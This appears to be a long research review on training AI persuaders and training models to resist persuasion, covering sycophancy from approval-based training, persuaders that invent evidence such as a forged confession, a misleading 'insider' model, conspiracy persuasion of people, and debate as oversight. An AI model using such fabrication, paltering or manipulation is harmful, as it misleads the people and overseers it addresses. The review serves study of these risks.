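Training a manipulator requires only choosing a belief p to instil, while training resistance requires finding out the correct answer y. The argument on AI safety forums that manipulation is easier to train than resistance rests on this difference. Cutting people off from all outside contact is a crude defence that needs no labels, but it would also keep out good arguments, including the ones from other people on which moral development depends.

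The need for labels also limits targets to practising on questions with known answers, while persuaders can train on tax policy, modern art or the prospects of a new company. If varied practice helps a skill to generalize, this difference alone could give persuaders the higher transfer ratio. A matched experiment of the kind described earlier would miss the effect, because it trains both sides on the same questions.

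The difference matters less in subjects where the correct answers are known, such as trivia, school examinations and much of mathematics. An experimenter can also make up a game and be the only one who knows its hidden facts. A developer who wants an honest persuader needs labels too. The persuaders trained on the Old Bailey cases gave more false information as training went on, and a developer can penalise that only by knowing the facts.

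On moral questions, it isn't even clear how to label an argument good or bad. If a person's own values are the standard, a persuader who changes those values also changes the standard, and the person may sincerely report afterwards that the argument was good. Without labels, a trainer could still present the case for each side in both orders and penalise a target whose verdict depends on which side spoke last. This would catch some mistakes, but a target that always says yes, whatever the arguments, would pass.

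### How rewarding agreement teaches compliance

Developers often use people's approval in place of the missing label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) name this as a common cause of sycophancy, the habit of putting agreeableness before accuracy.

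Training can shift a model's bias toward giving in without improving its discrimination between good and bad arguments. Suppose, as an invented example, that users who dispute an answer are wrong half the time, and that they approve of 90% of replies that give in to them and 40% of replies that don't, whoever is right. The model then gets the most approval by giving in every time, so training doesn't reward it for evaluating the argument. The effect would be weaker if raters checked the facts before approving.

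Training a model on human approval can also teach it to persuade. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* points out that when a system learns from an overseer's feedback, exploiting the overseer is part of its training objective, so it may learn to trick the human. The same reward could therefore make a model more willing to back down and better at persuading people, even if no one intended either.

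### Persuasion-Balanced Training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, built training data that rewards both resistance and receptiveness. In their method, Persuasion-Balanced Training, two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss trivia questions from TriviaQA, a dataset with an answer key. The models first answer each question separately, because otherwise the second model generally adopts the first one's answer.

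The models then take turns as persuader and target. A persuader writes one reply that appeals to logic, one that appeals to emotion and one that tries to establish its credibility. A target writes two replies, one after being told to agree where possible and the other after being told never to change its answer. Each reply starts a new branch, so the discussion becomes a tree of possible conversations. A branch ends when the models agree, and no discussion lasts more than four turns.

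Each reply y in the tree gets a score:

s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s(y′) over the direct replies y′ to y

correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. A reply that gives the right answer and leads to two more right answers scores 3. An alternative at the same point that gives in to a false claim and ends the discussion scores 0. The two replies form a preference pair, with the first marked as better. Because later answers count, a target that only says it disagrees can still score above 0 if the right answer comes up later in its branch.

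A separate model filtered out pairs whose replies gave essentially the same answer. In most of the remaining pairs, the better reply was the one that resisted, so the researchers discarded some of these to balance the two kinds of pair. They fine-tuned each model on the better replies, then gave it preference training on the pairs. For comparison, they trained resist-only and accept-only versions on the same amount of data, and they repeated every version three times with different random seeds.

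They tested the models in three ways. In the misinformation test, an adversary argued for a false answer over several rounds, and the researchers counted how often the target adopted it. In the "Are you sure?" test, the model answered a trivia question, met a user who doubted the answer without giving a reason, and then gave a final answer. The balanced test used new trivia discussions. In half of them the target had a right answer to keep, and in the other half it had a wrong answer to correct. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model than either of the two that produced the training discussions:

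| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% → 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% | 65.2% → 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% | 43.9% → 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% → 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training performs best if misinformation is the only test. But it cut the model's accuracy from 73.1% to 43.9% before any user had challenged an answer. Results varied widely between runs, and in some the model learned to refuse to answer. The trained model hardly changed its answers under challenge, yet its final accuracy was only about three points higher than that of the untrained model, which constantly backed down. It also rejected most corrections.

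The tradeoff shows more clearly in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Resist-only training mostly made the model less willing to change its answers. The share of right answers it kept rose from 27% to 55%, but the share of corrections it accepted fell from 59% to 19%. Balanced training made it better at telling good challenges from bad ones, and it kept 62% of its right answers while accepting 60% of corrections. However, balanced training also lowered the model's accuracy before any challenge from 61.6% to 54.7%.

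The misinformation test is also evidence of transfer. Training on trivia discussions cut the large model's misinformation rate by 38 points, even though the test questions came from three other collections. The gain on new trivia discussions was 26 points, but the two tests measure different things, so the ratio of these figures isn't a meaningful measure of transfer. The persuaders in training had already used logic, emotion and credibility, so these results are evidence about new questions but provide little evidence about new tactics.

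Transfer was also uneven. Balanced training lowered Mistral's average misinformation rate only from 44.0% to 41.8%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, it made both smaller models easier to mislead. Mistral's rate rose from 31% to 55% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 33% to 45%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with about 96% accuracy whether Llama-3.1-8B would change its answer from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other party sounded made no significant difference. The trained model seems to compare the two answers and take the more plausible one. That works on trivia, where plausible answers tend to be right, but popular misconceptions are plausible and wrong. This may explain the TruthfulQA results, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

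Balanced training also helped when models worked together. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of everyday reasoning, the untrained 70B model and its 8B partner averaged 78.5% accuracy after discussion when the smaller model answered first, and 73.2% when the larger one did. The model that answers first is the first to be influenced by the other, so the weaker model could lower the stronger one's accuracy. After the 70B model had balanced training, the averages were 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively. The best average barely changed, but the order mattered much less.

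### Corrections and misleading arguments in DuET-PD

Tan and colleagues extended this work to specialist knowledge and safety with a test called DuET-PD. It has 1,300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects such as law, physics and health, and 946 from SALAD-Bench, where the safe answer counts as the right one. A model first answers each question. If it is right, it receives three messages in favour of a wrong answer (the misleading arm). If it is wrong, it receives three messages in favour of the right answer (the corrective arm). The researchers ask the question again after each message, but leave these checks out of the conversation so that the model doesn't see its earlier answers to them. They run this procedure separately for six kinds of appeal and for simple repetition of the claim.

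GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge questions fell from 55.9% to 27.3% after three misleading messages, so it gave up about half of its right answers. It also accepted 85% of corrections. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97% of its right answers and accepted 99% of corrections, so it rarely resisted either misleading messages or corrections.

On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o was more reluctant than Llama-3.1-8B to change its answers, but it was also better at telling corrections from misleading claims. The flip rates give a d′ of about 1.0 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, though these figures are rough because the tests of corrections and misleading claims use different questions. The trade-off that Tan and colleagues see, in which more capable models become more stubborn, only partly describes these results. It fits the safety questions better, where GPT-4o gave up 12% of its right answers but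 accepted only 26% of corrections.

The quality of the argument mattered little. Across the seven open models, repeating a false claim worked 76% of the time, slightly more often than supporting it with evidence. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, evidence helped false claims about as much as corrections. Compared with bare repetition, it raised acceptance of false claims by 8.7 points and acceptance of corrections by 7.7 points. Corrections backed by evidence still succeeded far more often than false claims backed by evidence, in 86% of cases against 41%.

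Some models also show the kind of compliance that rewarding agreement could teach. On the safety questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 75% of its right answers, compared with 44% for the previous version. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 46% to 67% between versions. Both newer models also accepted more corrections, as one would expect if training had made them more agreeable in general. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit this explanation, because it gave up more right answers than Llama-3-8B but accepted fewer corrections. Tan and colleagues suggest preference training as a possible cause but didn't test it. All nine models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

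Telling Llama-3.1-8B to be cautious and critical made almost no difference on the knowledge questions. The researchers then used preference training, which taught the model to prefer ideal replies over its original ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote these ideal replies for each question and kind of appeal. A resist-only version learned to refute misleading messages, and a balanced version learned to accept corrections too. The table shows how often each version gave up a right answer ("misled") or a wrong one ("corrected"), and the d′ calculated from those two rates.

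| Training | Knowledge: misled | Knowledge: corrected | d′ | Safety: misled | Safety: corrected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 0.4 | 94.2% | 71.7% | −1.0 |
| Resist-only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.4 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| Resist-only, a fifth of the data | 72.1% | 92.3% | 0.8 | 13.6% | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| Balanced | 73.5% | 89.4% | 0.6 | 14.0% | 70.3% | 1.6 |

On knowledge questions, full resist-only training cut the misled rate by 90 points but did not change d′. The model rejected more arguments, good and bad, and was no better at telling them apart. Balanced training worked far better on safety, where accuracy after sustained misleading persuasion rose from 4.2% to 76.5%. On knowledge questions, the model still lost almost three-quarters of its right answers after balanced training.

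The type of question may explain the gap between the two subjects. A model can do well on SALAD-Bench by learning to choose the harmless option, whatever the argument. Training raised the model's accuracy there from 72% to 89% before any persuasion, which suggests that it learned something like this rule. No such rule exists for physics or law, and the model's initial accuracy on knowledge questions stayed at about 37% after training. A target without knowledge of the subject has little to check an argument against. If this explains the gap, part of what looks like poor resistance is a lack of knowledge, and general ability should help with it.

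The third row of the table complicates the case for balanced data. The model trained on a fifth of the resist-only examples did slightly better on knowledge in both respects than the balanced version, which was trained on about nine times as many examples. A little resistance training may be enough to offset a model's excessive agreeableness, and only more of it may make the model stubborn. The safe amount could be smaller for a model that starts out less compliant. The test questions came from the same two collections as the training questions, and the appeals were of the same kinds, so these results don't show how far the gains transfer.

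### Inoculation in people

Psychologists have run into the same problem when training people. Inoculation, or prebunking, means warning people that misleading material is coming and showing them some of it with a refutation. Some versions are short videos, and others are games, such as the online game Bad News. Studies typically reported that people identified more misinformation afterwards. In 2023, as Stafford recounts, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed data from these studies with signal detection theory. They found that people had become more inclined to call any news false but no better at telling false news from true.

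Other tests of Bad News haven't found that it improves discrimination either. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, playing the game made people's answers stricter and had little if any effect on discrimination. *Re-examining the bad news game* tested Indian participants on Indian headlines and varied which headlines they saw before and after playing. It found no significant overall change in discrimination or bias.

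The latest meta-analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), suggests otherwise. It combined 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 people and found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall. Stafford finds the analysis careful but notes that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies used false items with unusually obvious signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot the signs without getting better at judging ordinary news. The gain on familiar items would be real but would not transfer to others. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw and raises it only as a possibility.

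*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* also supports inoculation. Its 50-second videos made people better at distinguishing manipulative content. The 20-second versions mostly didn't, but they still helped people recognise the techniques, so naming a trick may be easier to teach than judging a message that might contain one. Where people do become more sceptical, the study's design may be partly responsible. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, mentions the balance of true and false items as one possible cause.

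*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reached the opposite conclusion to Simchon and colleagues from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation and media literacy lessons made people stricter about what they accepted as true, but no better at telling true news from false. This is weaker evidence about inoculation than theirs, because only about 4,200 of the participants were inoculated, some of them with feedback as well. Financial incentives did make people better at telling true news from false, without changing how strict they were. Paying people doesn't teach them how manipulation works, so some of those who accept false news can probably already tell that it is false when they have a reason to try.

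## Whether persuasive skill transfers to new targets and topics

A developer can train a persuader on any question, since scoring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But this helps little if the persuader only learns to persuade the model it practised on. In most tests so far, trained persuaders have kept much of their advantage against unfamiliar models, with at least one large exception. Fewer experiments have tested new topics, and in those, persuaders kept anywhere from about a third to all of their advantage.

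### How a persuader learns from its target

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* uses a simple version of the training. The persuader receives a claim, such as one from a debate website, and writes a message in favour of it. A second model, which stays fixed during training, reads the message and states its position on the claim. A program converts that position into a score and rewards the persuader for any movement towards the claim. The training algorithm then makes the persuader more likely to write messages like the successful ones, and the process repeats.

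A single reward at the end is less useful in a long conversation, because if the target agrees after eight messages, the reward doesn't show which of them helped. PROBE-RPO, the training method in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, addresses this by measuring the target's attitude after every reply.

The persuader is Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and its target is the larger Qwen3-14B playing a character. Each character has a reason to resist that is hidden from the persuader: a firm belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince the head of critical care to give up a sepsis protocol he helped pioneer.

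After each reply, a program copies the conversation and puts three yes-or-no questions to the copy. They ask whether the persuader has understood the character's worries, whether it is being persuasive, and whether the character feels more open to the proposal than before. The program then deletes the copy, so the questions never enter the real conversation. For question k after message t, the score is the difference between the probabilities that the target gives to the two answers:

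s_(t,k) = p(yes) − p(no)

Each score lies between −1 and +1. B_t is the average of the three, and the persuader's reward for message t is half the change in that average:

r_t = (B_t − B_(t−1)) ÷ 2

The persuader is rewarded for the change in the target, so it gets no reward if the target was already receptive. In another scenario, a lab manager wants a senior scientist to replicate a result before submitting it to a journal. The first two messages barely move him. The third offers a 30-day plan without forms or committees, and the average rises from −0.98 to +0.45, for a reward of about 0.72.

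The score also depends on the outcome: 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for an undecided ending and −3 for a rejection. A judge model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the persuader's strategy. The algorithm runs each scenario four times and makes the persuader more likely to write what it wrote in the highest-scoring conversations.

On 120 new scenarios, training raised the rate of full acceptance from 5.0% to 52.5%. Training with only the outcome and strategy rewards raised it to 35.8%. Most of the improvement came from getting the target to decide. The share of conversations that ended without a decision fell from 66% to 18%, while rejections rose from 4% to 9%. The trained persuader asked about the target's concerns in roughly 80% of its opening messages. Later it set out who would do what and by when, and asked for a commitment. These are familiar sales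 techniques, and none of them is specific to one listener or subject.

### New targets

The researchers then tried the trained persuader on two models it had never practised against, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. For comparison, they gave the same 60 scenarios to three persuaders without this training. Each column of the table gives one persuader's rate of full acceptance:

| Target | Trained Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-14B |
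|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (training target) | 51.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 11.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 10.0% |

The other columns don't suggest that Luna is easy to persuade, which could have explained the 75%. Claude Haiku did equally well against Luna and Qwen3-14B, and Qwen3-14B did worse against Luna than against a copy of itself.

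Without the untrained Qwen3-4B's scores against Luna and Haiku, only a rough lower limit on the transfer ratio is possible. Against the training target, the untrained Qwen3-4B succeeded in 5% of the 120 scenarios and the larger Qwen3-14B in 15%. If the untrained Qwen3-4B would also have done no better than Qwen3-14B against the new targets, training added at least 63 points against Luna and 35 against Haiku, compared with 47.5 against the training target. The transfer ratios would then be at least 1.3 and 0.7. Each percentage is based on only 60 conversations, so chance could shift any of them by a dozen points, but most of the gain clearly carried over to the new targets.

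However, the new targets are less novel than they appear, because all three models play their characters by the same written rules. They must end the conversation if the persuader's recent messages have added nothing, and accept a reasonable request once the persuader has resolved every concern. A persuader that has learned to satisfy those rules should do well against any model that follows them, and Luna may follow them more faithfully. Every persuader's prompt also recommends asking about concerns first and changing approach when an argument fails, so part of the trained skill is following this advice.

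In *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026), Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues found that transfer was much more uneven. Training raised their persuader's success rate against the model it was trained to persuade from about 24% to over 93%. It succeeded in 83% and 79% of cases against two unfamiliar models, but in only 25% against a third.

The transfer ratios depend on how well the untrained persuader would have done against the same three models. If it had succeeded 24% of the time against each, the ratios would be about 0.86, 0.80 and 0.01. The third ratio is at most 0.36 whatever the starting point, because a persuader that ends with a 25% success rate can't have gained more than 25 points. A developer who tested only the first two models would have concluded that the skill worked on nearly any target.

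A persuader can also adapt too closely to its practice cases, even when the target stays the same. PROBE-RPO normally gives the message-by-message reward a weight of 0.5. When the researchers doubled that weight, acceptance in training peaked at 58%, compared with 52% at the usual weight, but the best version reached only 30% on new scenarios. As training continued, success in training rose while success on new scenarios fell from 25.0% to 17.5%.

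The persuader with the doubled weight moved the target's attitude about as far as the successful one did, but got far fewer agreements. Asking about concerns raised the message-by-message reward most, while working out practical details did most to win acceptance. Conversation length probably doesn't explain the difference. Test conversations could run to ten turns and training conversations only to six, but the versions with lower weights did better under the longer limit. How well a persuader generalizes therefore depends partly on what it is rewarded for in training, as it did for the targets that learned to reject every correction.

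### New subjects

The PROBE-RPO test used new scenarios, but they came from a process similar to the one that produced the training scenarios. They covered everyday decisions about health, money, work, education and relationships. The test set was harder in that 95% of its scenarios involved high stakes, compared with 48% in training. Acceptance ranged from 41% on health to 68% on finance and commerce. These results are good evidence that the persuader hadn't memorised its training scenarios, but weaker evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar subject.

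*Persuasion from Within* (2026) allows a proper calculation. Its persuader is an insider that joins a group of models discussing test questions and tries to lead them to wrong answers. The insider trained only on MMLU-Pro, the collection of specialist questions that Tan and colleagues also used. On new questions from that collection, the trained insider lowered the group's accuracy by 29.0 points more than the untrained one did. On collections it had never seen, which included medical questions and logic problems, the extra damage was between 25.7 and 36.4 points:

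lowest transfer ratio = 25.7 ÷ 29.0 = 0.89

highest transfer ratio = 36.4 ÷ 29.0 = 1.26

So training helped the insider more on some subjects it hadn't practised than on those it had. The ratios support the claim that persuasive skill transfers, though the gap between persuasion and resistance is smaller than one might expect. The language model that learned to refuse harmful requests while another model attacked it had ratios of 0.82 to 0.88. That model faced new methods of attack, whereas the insider faced only new questions.

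The insider's task also stayed the same, which was to make a wrong answer look right to a group of models. That may require very little knowledge of medicine or logic. Much of the skill could lie in timing or in sounding sure. Selling a house or changing someone's vote would be a much bigger change of task.

### Persuading people about politics

All these targets were language models. Hundreds of thousands of practice conversations with people would be expensive, so experiments on human listeners usually measure persuasion without training a persuader first. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained persuaders and tested them on people. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models tried to move participants towards an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared these participants'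 opinions with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

The team tried two ways of making the models more persuasive. Fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment had no reliable effect. The more successful method used a reward model trained on 56,283 further conversations to predict how much each reply would change a listener's mind. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 percentage points to the average opinion change that two Llama models produced. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

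The reward model had learned from GPT-4o's conversations, so what it learned about persuading British adults carried over from one persuader to another. It helped less with models already trained extensively by commercial developers, adding only 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write drafts too similar to give the reward model much choice. Transfer to new issues remains untested, because the reward model's training conversations covered the same 707 issues as the experiments.

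The experiments also bear on the claim that general ability brings persuasive skill with little extra training. When the researchers gave models of different sizes identical conversational training, a tenfold increase in the computing used for initial training was associated with another 1.8 points of persuasion. They found no reliable link between scale and persuasion among models that had their developers' own training. Two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. General ability therefore helps, but a developer's post-training choices can matter more.

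### Dense claims and invented evidence

If a persuasive skill works on every subject, some component of it presumably does too. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for one by giving the models different instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques with a longer history in political campaigning did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values. Across the different instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

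The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The researchers checked 466,769 of them and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so listeners had little chance to look anything up.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Choosing replies with the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.3 points each, that accounts for about 0.35 points of a 2.3-point gain. The calculation is rough, because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing instructions and might not apply to the reward model. But if it is roughly right, most of the improvement came from something else, such as better claims or better timing.

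*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* describes prosecutor models trained on Old Bailey trials to convince a sceptical juror model, which starts out 10% sure of the defendant's guilt. Training increased the average shift in the juror's belief from 49 to 86 points for the smaller prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. Invented claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, one prosecutor invented a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a public house, although the court records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

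The larger persuader also invented claims in house sales and nutrition advice, more than twice as many as before training. In court, false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most closely associated with a change in the juror's belief. Logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts, and the reward did not distinguish them from the deceptive tactics.

But the juror was told that what the prosecutor's evidence revealed "is always true". A juror that believes this has no reason to doubt a forged confession. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of what persuaders learn when their targets can't check anything, but little evidence of how well forgery would work on a suspicious target.

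Persuading a model doesn't always require evidence. Tan and colleagues found that bare repetition worked as well as evidence on open models, and Ju and colleagues found that the best tactic changed with the claim. Messages packed with claims seem to work on people across a wide range of political issues, but no experiment has yet found a tactic that works on every subject and every kind of listener.

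Honest persuasion was harder to learn. When the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each forbidden tactic, it used these tactics less than half as often, and the reduction carried over to house sales and nutrition advice. But the shift in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter. Without the penalty, and with a shorter prompt, it had grown by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. Much of the skill that the models learned without the penalty seems to have depended on tactics that an honest persuader couldn't use.

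Persuaders who were taught to recognise fabrications became almost perfect at spotting invented claims, but they kept using forbidden tactics about as often as before, so the training was no substitute for the penalty.

### Whether the truth limits persuasion

If false claims were harder to defend than true ones, a persuader's skill would stop working on topics where the facts were against them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had earlier used conversations with an AI to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. MIT Sloan reported that even then, they warned the same technology might convince people of conspiracies.

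Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the warning in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In three experiments with 2,724 Americans, each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory.

GPT-4o was about as persuasive when arguing for a conspiracy theory as when arguing against one. According to *LLM은 음모론을 효과적으로 믿게 만들 수 있다*, a Korean summary of the paper, arguing for a conspiracy raised belief by an average of 13.7 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against one lowered it by 12.1. Those figures come from a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, but the standard version had almost the same effect. Participants also rated the model's arguments as stronger when it was promoting the conspiracy.

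When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only facts, its power to promote conspiracies fell by 67%, while its power to debunk them stayed the same. Its remaining power to promote them came partly from paltering, which means arranging true statements so that they leave a false impression. A persuader that can make things up can thus argue either side about equally well, but one that has to stick to the facts does much better when arguing for the truth. Nobody had trained GPT-4o for the task, so the experiments show how far its existing ability extended, but not how far additional training would extend it.

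The participants had been unsure to begin with, and nobody argued the other side. The harm was easy to undo if someone corrected it. After a second conversation that corrected the first, their belief dropped to 5.8 points below where it had started.

In a debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, who may know less than either, decides who is right. Researchers have proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

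There is some support for the idea that persuasive skill transfers to new targets and topics. In earlier debate experiments, optimising the debaters to win the judge's approval improved the outcome of the debates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* looked at subjective questions, which have no answer key. It measured each model's beliefs before the debates and found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, though a sincere debater can still be wrong.

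*Persuasion from Within* shows that discussion alone can fail to protect a group from a misleading insider. At full strength, when the insider also planned ahead using a learned model of the discussion, it lowered the group's accuracy by 38 to 53 points on unfamiliar sets of questions. The group lost 60% to 70% of the answers it would otherwise have got right, even though no other member was trying to mislead anyone. Unlike a debate, a group seeking agreement has no opponent whose job is to find the flaw.

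The truth also helps a persuader when the target already knows something about the subject. This may be why, in tests by Tan and colleagues, evidence persuaded GPT-4o to accept corrections far more often than false claims. A persuader may therefore do better or worse on a new topic simply because its target knows less or more about it.

### One skill or several

A transfer ratio near 1 suggests that the persuader has learned something general, but comparisons between different persuasion tests make this harder to believe. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* adapted nine published tests and ran them all on the same fifteen models. The tasks included persuading a simulated person to eat less meat, defending a wrong answer in a debate, and playing a con artist who asks for donations.

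The models ranked differently across the nine tests, which suggests that no single skill lay behind all of them. Seven different models each came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.25 across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, and random noise is unlikely to explain a figure that low.

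The tests disagree partly because some models refused to take part. A refusal scored zero, so a capable model that wouldn't run a con could rank below a weaker one that tried. Refusals lowered the average agreement by about a quarter, so without them it would still be only a little over 0.3. General ability explains some of the remaining disagreement. More generally capable models did better on most tests of rational persuasion, but two of the three manipulation tests showed no such pattern.

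The study also cites work by Zaman and colleagues, who placed six models in six situations that allowed manipulation. How often a model manipulated in one situation barely predicted how often it did so in another, with an average correlation of 0.055. That work does not address how well the models manipulate.

None of this directly contradicts the results on transfer, because a ranking compares models with each other, while the transfer ratio compares a model's scores before and after training. In a hypothetical case, model A succeeds in 60% of sales conversations and 30% of debates, and model B succeeds in 50% and 40%. If practice in sales then adds 20 points to all four scores, the transfer ratio is 1 for both models, but A still ranks higher in sales and B still ranks higher in debates. Because rankings can differ between tests in this way, a single persuasion score can't measure the whole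 ability. A developer who wants to know whether a persuader's training has spread has to test each kind of persuasion separately.

An insurance persuader gives an idea of how much can get lost on the way. Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PersuaRL*, trained small models on conversations about motor insurance. Four helper models estimate the customer's intent and mood, pick out key terms, and suggest a type of appeal. Reinforcement learning teaches a selector which helpers to consult before each reply. The team then tried the method on negotiations about travel, and a judge model rated the replies:

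| Model | Insurance: before → after | Travel: before → after | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.86 → 3.95 | 2.41 → 2.79 | 0.35 |
| Phi 3 mini | 2.79 → 3.86 | 2.37 → 2.72 | 0.33 |

About a third of the gain remained, far less than for the insider among the test questions. The measure is also weaker, because the judge rated single replies to prewritten conversations rather than whether a customer changed their mind. Kirti and colleagues write that they weren't claiming universal generalization, only checking whether their way of coordinating the helpers still gave some benefit in another field. The helpers had learned from insurance conversations, including terms such as "no claim bonus", and much of that knowledge doesn't help someone negotiate a trip.

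## Whether trained resistance transfers to new tactics and topics

Models resist persuasion much better on some subjects than on others, even without being trained to resist it. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions and then argued for the wrong answer. On average, the models held firm in 43.5% of cases on general facts and 37.7% on whether a text was hateful, but only 18.0% on medical research. GPT-4o-mini, the most resistant of the six, held firm in 84.0% of cases on general facts and 42.9% on medical research.

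GPT-4o wrote the persuasive messages, which relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. Some versions added statistics, politer wording or a claim that the sender was the target's supervisor. Each target model received up to four messages in a row. After each one, the researchers asked the original question again in a separate prompt and checked whether the model gave yes or no the higher probability. Like Tan and colleagues, they left this check out of the conversation. A model can reject an argument in its reply and still change its answer to the question, which reading only the replies would miss.

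The score is the share of all questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one, so any question it got wrong at the start counts as resistance. If the models knew less about medicine than about general facts, counting those questions this way would have raised their medical scores, and the real gap would be wider than the reported one.

A larger model wasn't always more resistant. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted in 49.3% of cases, and the 72-billion-parameter version in 32.5%. Most of the difference came from hate speech, where the scores were 61.1% and 19.6%. The larger model did slightly better on general facts. Huang and colleagues suggest that more extensive alignment training may have made the larger model more agreeable, but they didn't test this. The smaller model may also have answered more of the hate-speech questions wrong at the start,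 which would have raised its score.

### Training on past failures

The researchers then collected 9,497 cases in which a model had given up a right answer. For each model they used 400 cases for training and 100 for testing. Fine-tuning taught the model to name the persuader's tactic and keep its answer. For comparison, they gave the untrained models a simple instruction to hold on to correct answers when someone argued against them. The table gives the share of cases in which each model held firm:

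| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The test cases came from the same pool as the training cases, with the same subjects and kinds of appeal. The Llama models therefore failed to learn resistance, rather than learning it and failing to transfer it. For the same reason, GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% does not measure how well it would cope with a new tactic.

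The instruction alone gave GPT-4o-mini about nine-tenths of the improvement that fine-tuning did, so the model could evidently resist already and mostly needed to be told to. The instruction beat fine-tuning on both Llama models, although the smaller one did better with fine-tuning (30.5% against 14.4%) when it had to state its confidence with every answer. The persuaders always argued for the wrong answer, so these scores don't measure whether a model changes its answer when it should.

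### Teaching a model to ignore a hint

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer under pressure as it would without it. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version in which the model first answers a question with no hint in it. The researchers then add a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B, and fine-tune the model to give its original answer anyway.

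Training a model to stick to its own earlier answer requires no answer key, so a developer can train resistance even on questions that nobody has settled. But the model also learns to keep its wrong answers.

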